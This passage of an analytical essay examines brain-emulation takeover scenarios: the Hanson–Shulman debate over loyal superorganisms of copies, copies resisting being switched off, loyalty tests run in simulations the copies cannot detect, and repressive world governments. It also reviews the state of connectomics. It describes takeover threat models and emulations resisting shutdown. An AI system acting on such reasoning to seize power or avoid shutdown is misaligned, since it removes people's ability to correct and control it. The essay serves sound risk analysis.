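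Whether Hanson's world is an existential catastrophe therefore depends partly on the dispute about total utilitarianism. Someone who adds up the value of all lives might rate it highly, since it could contain enormous numbers of people glad to exist. But even without a tyrant, hiring decisions would have given almost everybody the temperament of a few dozen unusually hard-working people, so this world might also realize only a narrow band of what is possible, in Bostrom's phrase.

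Hanson also doubted that the laws Hughes wanted would work. He imagined that an upload costs $1 a year to run, the legal minimum wage is $100 a year, and an upload wants to start a business with 10,000 workers. Legal employees would cost him $1 million a year. He could instead run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 a year, plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies would presumably not complain. To stop him, the authorities might have to inspect every computer that could run an upload efficiently. They would have to do so everywhere, because a single country that allowed low wages would attract the business. Both men accepted that such limits would require global governance, and a world government strong enough to search every computer would bring dangers of its own.

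### Why Hanson did not expect a revolt

Uploads who outnumbered humans and thought faster might refuse to repay their loans and take everything by force. In his 1994 essay, Hanson compared this with a plot by short people to kill all the tall people. He pointed out that many groups could seize power if their members coordinated, but they rarely try. Short people know that another group, such as blonds, might be killed next, and some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their masters. He therefore wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people, and to borrow and trade through the same institutions. He warned against banishing them to space, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property.

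This comparison is weaker for copies of one person. A short person who proposed a massacre would have to trust strangers, any of whom might go to the police. An upload could predict fairly well how its near-duplicates would respond, because it would know how it would respond itself. Copies would also have less reason to fear being the next victims. Short people differ in hair colour, religion and much else, so an alliance of the short could easily split, whereas copies of one person have fewer differences to split over. Hanson's point about friendship is stronger. A copy that had worked among other people for ten years would have friends and loyalties that its original never had, though a copy newly started from an old file would not.

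Hanson and Shulman had already argued about this on the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2008, after Hanson posted *Emulations Go Foom*. Shulman suggested that the first successful project could copy clever people who shared an ideology, turning a few thousand experts into millions with the same aims. Hanson replied that a company seeking profit would choose people for their sanity and earning power, and that few of them would be fanatically loyal. He asked, "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment into factions?"

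Hanson's question is a good one, but in the debate with Hughes he had relied on copies being loyal. He assumed that none of John Smith's 10,000 workers would report him and demand a hundred times the pay, though any of them could. They might keep quiet out of self-interest, since a copy that exposed the business could lose the job it existed to do. Joining a coup would take more devotion than keeping quiet. Still, 10,000 ordinary employees could hardly keep such a secret, so even on Hanson's assumptions copies seem much better conspirators than other people.

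Shulman also doubted that anyone would let a company choose whom to copy. He thought an American or Chinese president who understood what was coming would nationalize the project and then select for loyalty. Hanson objected that this kind of reasoning makes peace impossible, because everybody prepares for total war on the assumption that everybody else is doing so. His objection gives leaders a reason to avoid this reasoning, but it doesn't show that they would avoid it.

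In the same exchange, Shulman described a conflict that integration might not prevent. Millions of copies of a programmer called Alice live on Google's computers and specialize in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of another upload, Bob, offer to do the new work more cheaply. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware, so Google is about to switch them off. They might accept this, or use politics or violence to stay alive, with help from other uploads who expected to be next. Under Hanson's assumptions, this situation would recur whenever an improvement in training made another family of copies obsolete.

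Shulman argued that this creates a dilemma. Humans can keep their property only if uploads are so obedient that whole families of copies regularly let their creditors switch them off. But if anyone can produce uploads that obedient, somebody could use them to take over the world. The argument has a gap, because an upload might honour a contract that ends its life and still refuse to shoot anyone. The gap may be small in practice, since an employer who can test thousands of people for willingness to be switched off could also test them for willingness to follow orders.

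### Groups whose members will die for them

In his 2010 paper, Shulman explained why competition might produce such loyalty even if nobody intended it. He defined a superorganism, a term biologists use for colonies of ants or bees, as a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He focused more on routine sacrifices than heroic ones, because an upload willing to be deleted would be much cheaper to employ.

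People do their best work for only a small part of the day. An employer could save an upload at its most alert, start a copy from that file whenever a short task came in, and delete the copy afterward. To use invented figures, an ordinary upload that works 10 hours a day at an average of 70% of its best performance does the equivalent of 7 hours of peak work. The same computer running one fresh copy after another does 24 hours, or about 3.4 times as much. Shulman thought this method might multiply output severalfold for any task that took less than about an hour. The method also means starting and ending enormous numbers of short lives, and an upload that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape.

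The method would help with training too. A superorganism could teach a million copies of one member in different ways, keep the best student as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. It could run Salamon's trial-and-error search for better brain software in the same way. As these gains added up, uploads who refused to take part would fall further behind, particularly if a technique that improved one mind didn't help others.

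When wages are close to the cost of survival, a small advantage can drive everyone else out. If an upload earns $10,000 a year and spends all of it on hardware, a rival who does 10% more work on the same hardware can offer $11,000 for it. The first upload cannot match this and loses the hardware. For this reason, Shulman expected superorganisms to make up most of an unregulated upload population. A country could forbid them, but if economies doubled in size every few weeks, it might soon be powerless against a country that allowed them.

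The first members would have to come from people who already felt this way, or nearly did. Shulman noted that some people see little harm in being destroyed and replaced by an exact copy. In a survey he cited, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teletransporter, which destroys the body and builds a duplicate elsewhere. The survey is weak support, because accepting one's own replacement is different from dying so that a sibling copy can carry on. Shulman acknowledged this difference and suggested other possible motives. A soldier willing to die once for a country might do so millions of times if other copies could take up the soldier's commitments. An upload about to split into two might also want both successors to care about each other as much as it cares about each of them.

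Such loyalty would free a ruler from depending on officials who might disobey. A superorganism could test a member thoroughly, save it, and staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force with billions of copies. It would replace each copy after a short period of work with a fresh one from the same file, before experience could change its mind. Shulman imagined one such police officer for every other resident. He wrote that a government could use them to prevent anyone from having weapons of mass destruction, to enforce a liberal constitution, or to create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

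Shulman also thought that superorganisms would be more dangerous in war. In his example, whichever of two powers strikes first will destroy the other, but retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's population. That prospect deters ordinary people. A superorganism might see the losses as routine, because it could replace its lost members as soon as it had built new computers with what it captured. Hanson had written in 1994 that uploads had no clear military implications beyond the speed of the change, and he treated soldiers with backups as one more kind of cheap labour. His account leaves out the effect on nuclear deterrence, which works only on an enemy that minds losing most of its people.

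The same techniques could help rivals make peace. Rival countries often cannot agree to ban a dangerous technology because neither will admit the other's inspectors, who might be spies. Shulman proposed joint inspection teams of copies from each side. They would work inside a program whose code both sides could read, and could send only short public messages, which would be hard to use for passing secrets. Each side would regularly return its inspectors to an earlier saved state so that they forgot what they had learned. If enough countries joined, the arrangement could grow into a singleton without conquest.

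Shulman therefore saw superorganisms as both a danger and a possible remedy for the destructive competition among uploads that Bostrom also feared. He recommended choosing, testing and training the earliest uploads carefully, hoping that benevolent ones would form the first superorganisms. But by the time anyone set up a singleton, selection might already have made the uploads' values quite inhuman.

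If Shulman is right, a takeover does not need the runaway self-improvement that Bostrom's scenario depends on. A billion copies of a capable person, all wanting the same thing and running at high speed, might be enough. They would still need a great deal of hardware, and the faster they got it, the less time other projects would have to catch up. But how well the copies stayed united would matter much more than how much each gain in intelligence sped up the next.

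### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in October 2011 in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He accepted that creatures with the same values can coordinate better, but he thought shared values were less useful and harder to achieve than Shulman supposed. The parts of one animal's brain work closely together, while members of a species mostly pursue their own ends. Teams and firms likewise agree on more than nations do. If shared values were so useful and easy to achieve, he would expect evolution and history to have produced more of them on a large scale.

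Part of the difficulty comes from how minds store values. Hanson suspected Shulman of picturing values as a small file that every part of a large system could share with almost no effort. In a real mind, values may be tangled up with everything else, so that a copy's aims shift as it adapts to its job, and finding and reversing those shifts could take a lot of work. This objection is strong against a superorganism whose members live and learn for years, but weaker against one that keeps replacing its members with new copies of the same saved upload, because it doesn't have to find the shifts.

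Hanson replied that constant replacement would slow innovation. If one copy spends a year learning to design bridges and another spends it learning to treat patients, nobody knows how to merge them into one upload with both skills. A group that kept returning to one master version would lose most of what its copies learned. It could keep a separate master for each job, but then the masters would drift apart. He added that evolution had already strongly favored loyalty to teams in humans, and that making them more loyal still would probably weaken some other trait, such as mental agility.

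These drawbacks would be serious for researchers but much less so for guards. A guard watching for the same forbidden acts every day does not need last year's experience, and a ruler may prefer guards with limited mental agility. Hanson's reply is therefore more convincing about who would win in a competitive market than about who could hold power afterward.

He also argued that ordinary contracts would bring most of the economic gains without requiring uploads to be devoted to a group. Before making a short-lived copy, an upload could agree that the copy would receive certain resources and that its life would end when it could no longer pay for hardware. He noted that farmers have long worked under similar terms, since they starved if their land did not produce enough food. Uploads would already need property rights to protect themselves from other people's copies, and they could easily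 apply the same rules among copies of one person.

The reply works best inside a country with functioning courts. It is weaker against Shulman's war example, because no court can make a nuclear power keep its promises, and Hanson conceded that coordination can bring huge gains in war. In a lawless transition, with several governments racing to copy their most trusted officers, loyalty might be worth more than innovation.

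Finally, Hanson argued that even if the benefits of shared values outweighed the drawbacks, this would justify groups somewhat larger than today's firms, but not a group the size of the world. Shulman thought that fast growth and military advantage could allow one group to reach that size. Nobody can settle this by looking at existing organizations, because none of them can restore its members each evening to the state they were in that morning.

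### *The Age of Em*

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expanded the 1994 essay into a book about the society that cheap brain emulations, or "ems", would create. The essay had used a contract lawyer as an example, and in an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson similarly imagined training one em to be a good lawyer and then making a billion copies. The book still assumes that uploads will arrive long before human-level AI, and expects AI to be less than halfway there when they do. That assumption looks less plausible now than it did in 2016.

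The first few dozen uploads have become about a thousand. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, and expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans. Once a thousand people have been scanned and researchers have found a thousand useful adjustments to their minds, he expects almost all wages to be within a factor of about four of the cost of hardware. The typical em would be about as exceptional as today's heads of state and Olympic champions, and might work 12 hours a day. It would be harder for one clan to take over if there were a thousand clans rather than a few dozen, but the world would still contain a very small sample of human characters.

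In Hanson's book, short-lived copies called spurs do most of the ems' work. Such copies are also central to Shulman's paper. An em makes a spur at the start of a working day, and by the end of the day the spur has retired or ended. Hanson estimates the saving at a factor of two or three, but spurs miss the chance to learn from their work. He expects most ems to think of an ending spur as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember.

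Hanson also gives clans a much larger role than the 2008 example of warring twins suggests. Ems trust their clans more than people trust their families or identical twins, and each clan acts as a unit when it borrows money, accepts legal liability and takes part in politics. Clans try to keep their members from competing or arguing with each other. Hanson considers favouritism within clans a serious problem, and expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of cities and firms unless ems find ways to restrain them. Strong central rulers also become more feasible, because a leader can think faster than everyone else and fill sensitive posts with copies of itself.

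Ems might be loyal partly because they could never be sure they were unobserved. In the book, they agree to enter occasional simulations that they cannot tell apart from real life. An em that suddenly had a chance to betray its employer would suspect a test and behave well. Such tests would make betrayal rare under a decent government, but they would also make ems unlikely to resist a bad one.

Hanson came to agree partly with Shulman on all these points, but he did not predict a single ruling group. The clans in his book remain rivals, constrained by markets and by each other. He judged it quite unlikely that an AI would suddenly explode in intelligence in one place and take over the world.

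Humans in the book live on their investments. Hanson hoped that ems would leave them alone, much as workers today do not kill retired people and take their savings, because doing so would endanger the laws and institutions everyone depends on. The economist Bryan Caplan was unconvinced (Econlib, 2016). Ems would live through thousands of years in one human year. He calculated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance in a single human year would be about 40%.

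That figure corresponds to roughly 100 generations, each with the same independent risk. The risk might fall as peaceful customs took hold, but even 0.1% per generation would add up to nearly 10% in a year. Hanson replied, in an exchange Econlib (2016) also published, that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what would happen after the em era, which might last a year or two. Caplan pressed him on whether the calculation was wrong.

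Caplan did not expect a revolt, because he thought employers would mostly copy humble, obedient workaholics, and that these ems would be too docile to threaten anyone. Their docility would make humans safer from the ems themselves, but it would leave humans exposed to any employer or government that came to control most of the ems, because the ems would be unlikely to refuse its orders.

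## Brain emulation as a route to superintelligence

Bostrom's takeover scenario supposes that uploads arrive before human-level AI. When he wrote it, nobody could build either, and people could hope to reach superintelligence by writing a program or by copying a brain and improving the copy. Researchers have since mapped every neuron in a fruit fly's brain, but they still cannot emulate that brain faithfully, and a human brain has more than half a million times as many neurons. Meanwhile, AI systems have begun to prove major open conjectures.

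### How to emulate a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation produces them for the same reasons, by reproducing what happens inside the brain at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. Bostrom's upload has to be an emulation because the scenario depends on a real person's values surviving the transfer.

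Making one takes four steps:

1. Preserve and scan the brain. Technicians fix the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices that are often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain.
2. Trace the wiring. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, where neurons pass signals to each other. People then correct the places where it has split one neuron or merged two. The finished wiring diagram is a connectome.
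3. Work out how the cells behave. A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how readily each one fires or how its connections change with experience. Researchers learn this mostly by recording and stimulating neurons in living animals.
4. Run the model. A computer calculates how every neuron responds to its inputs, many times a second, while the model receives sensations from a real or virtual body and controls its movements.

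### The 2008 roadmap

In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute invited experts in neuroscience, scanning and computing to a two-day workshop in Oxford. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, turned the results into a roadmap. They did not know how much detail a faithful copy would need, so they set out eleven levels, from models of whole brain regions down to quantum effects. For most levels, they estimated the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time and the earliest year in which $1 million would buy it. Four of them were:

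| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron as a simple unit that fires or stays silent | 10^18 | 2019 |
| Electrical currents in the parts of each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 |
| Concentrations of chemicals as well | 10^25 | 2044 |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 |

Most of the workshop's participants expected one of the first three to be enough. But the physicist Richard Jones argued that an emulation would have to model the brain down to its molecules and is therefore infeasible, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

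Computing has become cheaper more slowly than the roadmap projected. An H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 67 trillion of the relevant operations per second, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo. Reaching 10^18 operations per second would take about 15,000 H100s, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Sandberg and Bostrom thought that extending existing technology could make emulation possible, whereas nobody could measure how far AI was from success. AI researchers were less impressed by emulation. Bostrom and Vincent Müller later asked several groups of experts which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and let them choose more than one. Emulation got 46% among people who attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what humans can, and 0% among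 the hundred most-cited authors in AI.

### Wiring diagrams from worm to human

In September 2026 a consortium published a map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest complete connectome so far. It contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. The table compares the fly's nervous system with others.

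| Nervous system | Neurons | What researchers have mapped |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | All of it, in 1986 |
| Fruit fly larva | 3,000 | All of it, in 2023 |
| Female fruit fly, brain only | About 140,000 | All of it, in 2024 |
| Male fruit fly, with nerve cord | 166,700 | All of it, in 2026 |
| Mouse brain | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre of cortex with about 120,000 neurons, mostly not proofread |
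| Human brain | About 86 billion | A cubic millimetre of cortex with about 16,000 cells, of which 104 are fully proofread |

The human sample is less than a millionth of a whole brain. The next targets are modest. The fly researchers plan to map the brains of small fish, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe efforts to map 2–3% of a mouse brain.

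Proofreading has been the main obstacle. Proofreading the male fly connectome took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, or about half an hour per neuron. A mouse neuron is much larger and can take 40 hours or more, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*. Google's tracing software PATHFINDER cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80, which would bring those 40 hours down to half an hour. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still take about 24 million years of full-time work, so software would have to do almost all the checking.

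The worm's connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent connectomes of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. To map a whole brain for $1 billion, the price would have to fall to about $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent per neuron for a human.

Schons, a physician who led the 2025 report, nevertheless became more optimistic while working on it. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years, with $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million might be enough, though elsewhere in the same essay he puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions. He is relying on better software and two newer techniques. Expansion microscopy uses a polymer like the one in diapers to swell the tissue to up to twenty times its normal size, so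 that synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. Protein barcodes give each neuron its own colour, which makes it easier to follow.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome is not enough by itself to emulate a nervous system. Researchers have had the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* for forty years and still cannot emulate it faithfully, partly because they have only limited recordings of its neural activity. The best recordings cover about half of its neurons for a few minutes, in immobilized worms. Recording from a crawling worm is harder because its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second and its body twists into shapes that no tracking software can follow.

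Larger animals pose a different problem, because most of their neurons lie too deep for a microscope to see. Scientists can record up to a million neurons in a mouse about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Schons calculates that a complete recording of a human brain would need 17.2 trillion measurements a second. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anybody will make a complete recording of even a mouse brain in the foreseeable future. They recommend studying small animals, in which researchers can measure both wiring and activity, learning to predict the activity from the wiring and chemistry, and then applying the same rules to bigger brains. The plan is sensible, but nobody knows whether rules learned from small animals will work for humans.

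Learning may be the hardest brain function to emulate. Neuroscientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds within a few milliseconds. They know much less about how its connections change over hours and days, because imaging a synapse in enough detail destroys the tissue, so they cannot image the same synapse again the next day. An emulation whose connections did not change would behave plausibly for seconds or minutes and then drift, because it could not form new memories.

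If the rules were slightly wrong, the upload might still seem normal at first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* compares the likely effect to that of long-term drug use, which leaves a person recognizable but changes their emotions, learning and personality.

### What the simulations have reproduced

In 2024 a group at Berkeley built a model of the fruit fly's brain from the connectome of a female fly. The researchers sent simulated sugar signals to the model's taste neurons and let the activity spread through the network. The model's firing rates and rhythms roughly matched recordings from real flies, and it reproduced the brain activity for one act of feeding and one of grooming. But the researchers had to silence most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and the model could not fly, learn or court a mate.

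In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems went further and announced an emulation of more than 125,000 fly neurons and 50 million synapses, connected to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* describes the company's video, in which a virtual fly walks around a sandpit looking for banana and occasionally stops to groom itself. The company's chief executive seemed to confirm that it had uploaded a fly. Carboncopies, which promotes brain emulation, responded by calling for agreed definitions and tests of success.

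A virtual animal's realistic walk is weak evidence that its brain model is accurate. *The digital sphinx*, a paper written largely to rebut Eon's claim, describes a virtual fly body connected to a model of a worm's brain. The researchers trained an extra network to translate between the two, and the fly walked. Worms have no legs, so most of the skill must have come from the training. After the release of the male connectome, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. The neuroscientist Mineault found similar problems with these in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). The maker of one demonstration admitted that it worked on one music track but failed on others. Mineault stated that nobody has uploaded a fly.

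Detailed models of the mouse brain cover only parts of it, such as 50,000 neurons in a column of the visual cortex. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so about five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours to compute. The researchers guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which is far too coarse to show single cells. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, five to ten times fewer than in a real brain. The experiment showed that a computer can simulate a network with as many neurons as a human brain, but it didn't show that anyone knows how to wire that network to copy a person.

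Newer plans are also at an early stage. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, November 2026) reported on a project to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and noted doubts about its usefulness and feasibility. A model trained to match such data would count as an emulation only if it also reproduced the processes that produced the data.

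### Uploads after AI

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away. Schons expects a good emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young fish's, in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he optimistically estimates that a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. But he says the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later.

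He also expects the first human emulation to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. It would have no particular person's memories or loyalties, so the egoistical upload in Bostrom's scenario would require a further advance, though perhaps a fairly small one. The 2026 memo suggests that people differ mostly in their wiring, not in the rules by which their neurons change. If so, once scientists knew those rules, copying another individual would mainly require another scan.

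Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. AI attracts hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and even most optimists in 2002 would have thought its recent mathematical results were a long way off. Whether current AI systems already count as human-level is debatable, but it is hard to argue that a human upload will reach that level first, since uploading requires several methods that nobody has invented. On present trends, Bostrom's starting premise is almost certainly false.

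A later upload would also be in a much weaker position than the one he imagined. The memo estimates that running one in real time would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips, mostly to hold the state of all its synapses in memory. At $2 an hour each, 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. All the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 would support about 2,000 uploads.

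The upload also wouldn't think very fast, because the chips would have to exchange signals after every tenth of a millisecond of brain time, which limits the speed to about five times human speed. A three-month lead would then give the upload 15 months of thinking, compared with 250 years at a thousand times human speed.

These figures are for early uploads, which engineers could probably make much cheaper. The memo cites an estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith that 10^15 operations per second might be enough to match the brain's mental work, about a thousandth of what a detailed emulation needs. But engineers could reach that level only by replacing parts of the emulation with simpler networks, which might not preserve the person. AI would also be getting cheaper in the meantime.

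### How much AI could speed up emulation

If AI comes first, it might build the uploads. It can already trace neurons, and it could design experiments and write better simulation software. Schons doubts that this will shorten the project dramatically, because so much of the work is handling tissue. Suppose an emulation project would take 20 years, with 12 spent on analysis and programming and 8 on growing cells, staining, slicing and imaging. If AI made the analysis and programming 100 times faster, the project would still take just over 8 years.

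With enough equipment, though, some of those 8 years may be avoidable. In the 2026 memo's scenario, a laboratory divides a human brain into 1.2 million one-cubic-millimetre blocks, then expands and images them in parallel. To finish in a year, it would need about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 workers, or robots to replace the workers. Finishing in three months would take about four times as many of each. Only the chemical preparation has a fixed minimum duration, which is several weeks.

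The remaining delay comes from testing. Cultured neurons need one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them. The scan destroys the brain, so a team that forgot to record an important molecule could not go back for it. The team would so want to practise on at least one whole mouse first. By the memo's estimate, these steps together would take even a superintelligent AI about six months if everything worked the first time, and more realistically over a year. Salamon had considered the same order of events, in which a limited AI produces emulations that help produce a more advanced AI.

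In that case, the upload would be a product of somebody's AI. Whoever controlled the AI would decide whom to scan and would already hold more power than the upload could gain just by being uploaded.

### Whether uploads would be safer than AI

Salamon and Shulman saw emulation as a stage that could lead to AI, since emulated researchers could invent it as human ones can, only faster. The question was whether they would do it more safely, and Salamon thought they probably would. Human researchers see computers get faster every year while their own minds stay the same, and she quoted a joke by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Emulations would speed up along with the computers, and could keep a closer watch on the AI programs they were testing. They might also take a longer view, since they could expect to live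 very long lives.

She was least sure that anyone could make emulation come first. It depends on hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and progress in all three also helps people build brain-like AI. Bostrom developed this worry in *Superintelligence*, where he argued that scientists might discover how the cortex learns long before they could copy a particular person's attachments and scruples. Engineers could then build a powerful learning machine from that discovery alone. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* notes that an AI based on only a few insights from the brain might be very unlike a human. A programme meant to produce uploads could therefore produce something more alien than either an upload or an AI designed with safety in mind.

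Bostrom also noted that starting with emulation means going through two dangerous transitions, because AI would still follow. Suppose, using invented numbers, that going straight to AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe. If emulation carries a 10% risk of its own and lowers the later risk from AI to 25%, the total risk is 32.5%, slightly worse than going straight to AI. If it lowers the later risk to 15%, the total is 23.5%, and starting with emulation is safer. The case for emulation therefore depends on uploads being much better than ordinary people at making AI safe.

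Brain-inspired AI is now much less of a worry, because today's leading systems have architectures quite unlike the brain's and neuroscientists contributed little to their recent progress. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would make advanced AI arrive about a day sooner. It would make emulation arrive only about 0.3 months sooner, because AI would soon redo most of the work. So there is little reason now to fund emulation for safety or to oppose it as dangerous.

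Eckersley and Sandberg compared ways of developing emulation, paying particular attention to who would have access to it. They argued that if owners can keep their computers secure, publishing the methods would make emulation safer, presumably because no single project could then get far ahead. If computers are hopelessly insecure, openness might make things worse, since anyone who stole processing time would also have the software to run emulations. They tentatively favoured openness, and the fly researchers have likewise put their whole map online. Eckersley and Sandberg also preferred emulation to arrive early, while computers are still slow, which looks harder to achieve if scanning takes until the 2040s.

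Even with time to spare, a human mind may not be a better foundation for a superintelligence than a program. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that researchers can see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside a brain, and have put much more effort into testing and correcting language models. Like Salamon, it warns that enhancement could change a person's character. These are good reasons not to assume that an upload would stay trustworthy. They are weaker as a defence of AI, because researchers still struggle to predict what a model will do when the stakes are high, while others can examine decades of conduct by a person who volunteers for scanning.

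According to the memo, uploads could matter for safety in one situation, where governments agree to halt AI development because it has become too dangerous, and then use emulations of trusted people to make progress without it. The memo estimates a chance of about 1% that such a halt holds and uploads are useful. The halt would also restore the premise of Bostrom's scenario, because with advanced AI forbidden and emulation allowed, the first person to be uploaded and enhanced would have no artificial rivals. A treaty of this kind would therefore need to restrict the enhancement of uploads as strictly as it restricted AI.

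## A repressive world government that lasts

A world dictatorship could arise without anyone copying a brain. Governments have already forced a single set of beliefs on hundreds of millions of people, some for decades. None ruled the whole world or kept power permanently, and Bostrom's third shriek requires a government that does both.

### Two routes in the 2002 paper

Bostrom described the repressive regime in two paragraphs, each giving a different route to it. In the first, people form an intolerant world government, perhaps because of mistaken religious or ethical convictions. The government is stable and allows only a very small part of the good that posthuman beings could enjoy. Bostrom did not say how it would come to power.

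Suppose a religious movement governs the world at a time when people can live for centuries and enhance their minds. The movement welcomes these technologies but lets people use them only for worship and the work that supports it. Nobody may write a novel, marry an unbeliever or emigrate to another planet. People might be healthier and cleverer than anyone alive today, so humanity would have become posthuman, but they could do very little with their abilities.

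Strong convictions make a government more intrusive than greed does. A ruler who believes salvation depends on what people do at home has a very good reason to care about it, while one who only wants to be rich has little reason to care once people have paid their taxes. In *Governance by True Believers*, Congleton (2020) studies rulers who put "supreme duties" ahead of their other aims. He agrees with earlier research by Peter Bernholz that totalitarian belief systems motivated many of the worst governments in history.

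In Bostrom's second route, a small group of people controls the first superintelligence and can choose its goals. If it arises suddenly and is powerful enough to take over the world, the future may reflect only the peculiar values of its owners or designers. They would not need a mass movement or even a popular idea. But this route relies on the same kind of sudden runaway as the upload scenario, so the same doubts apply.

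Better methods of getting machines to follow instructions would reduce the danger of a flawed superintelligence but not that of a repressive world government, where the machine does exactly what its owners want. They might even increase this second danger, since a group that trusted its machine would be more willing to give it control of the world. Bostrom added that the outcome would be a shriek only if the group had the wrong values. If the owners told their superintelligence to keep the peace and otherwise leave people alone, most of what is valuable about the future might survive.

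### A world government that stops technology

In the crunch version, a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world and prevents people from ever becoming posthuman. Bostrom suggested that advanced surveillance or mind control could protect its government from insurrection. The movement in the example above would cause a crunch instead of a shriek if it banned life extension and enhancement outright.

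The two kinds of government would face different problems in staying in power. One that has stopped technology would not have to fear that its subjects will become much cleverer or invent a weapon its police have not seen. But it depends on surveillance equipment that only skilled engineers can maintain, and it has to stop those engineers from inventing anything else. A government that allows enhancement may end up ruling people more intelligent than its officials. It could avoid this by enhancing only its officials, and its subjects would then have even less chance of overthrowing it than people under past dictatorships had.

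Bostrom also pointed out that progress could stop permanently without a world government. Many regions struggle to build institutions that support growth, and in many places progress has stalled or reversed for long periods. He listed any such static social arrangement under the same heading.

### Who decides which convictions are mistaken

A devout member of the movement in the example would not regard its rule as a disaster. He would think that a world devoted to worship contained everything that matters, and that the missing novels were no loss. Bostrom assumes in his scenario that this believer is wrong. Bostrom admitted that nobody can say which futures are shrieks without knowing what is desirable.

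Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that any definition of existential risk based on lost value ties the field to the values of a particular group. In their view, this group combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, which is roughly the view that the best choice is often the one with the best effects on the far future. They cite evidence that few people share this outlook. In one survey of philosophers, only 23.6% identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. The second survey covered only members, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many other people would accept the association's ideas.

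Toby Ord avoids the word "desirable" in his definition by referring only to humanity's long-term potential. He proposes that people first make the world safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" about what to do with it. Cremer and Kemp object that this order is wrong, because to prevent dystopias, people must already have some idea of which futures are dystopias.

Their best example is stagnation. Bostrom's definition puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress in the same category as near-term extinction in a nuclear war, and many people would find that classification absurd. An ecological movement that brought about such a world might consider it a triumph, and it is not obvious that the movement would be wrong.

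The objection is much weaker against a repressive regime. Cremer and Kemp accept that almost nobody would want to live in some futures, and they suggest that researchers could start by specifying dystopias that most theories of value would reject. A permanent world government that enforces one creed seems a good candidate. No religion includes much more than a third of the world's people, so whichever one the government enforced, most people would consider it false. They could all oppose the enforcement without agreeing on which religion is true. Even believers in that religion have some reason to worry, because a government that punishes dissent is unlikely to notice if it has misunderstood the faith.

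Another possible test is whether the people who live in a world want it. Ord classifies dystopias this way in a passage quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. A world like Orwell's, which a regime imposes on unwilling subjects, is an "enforced" dystopia. This test lets the subjects, rather than philosophers, judge whether their world is desirable. But it fails if the regime can change what its subjects want. The citizens of Huxley's *Brave New World* are content because the state has bred, trained and drugged them to be.

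### How totalitarian regimes have ended

Totalitarian governments have tried to change what people want. In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bryan Caplan asks whether such a government could last indefinitely. Caplan is the economist who questioned Hanson's hopes for peaceful ems.

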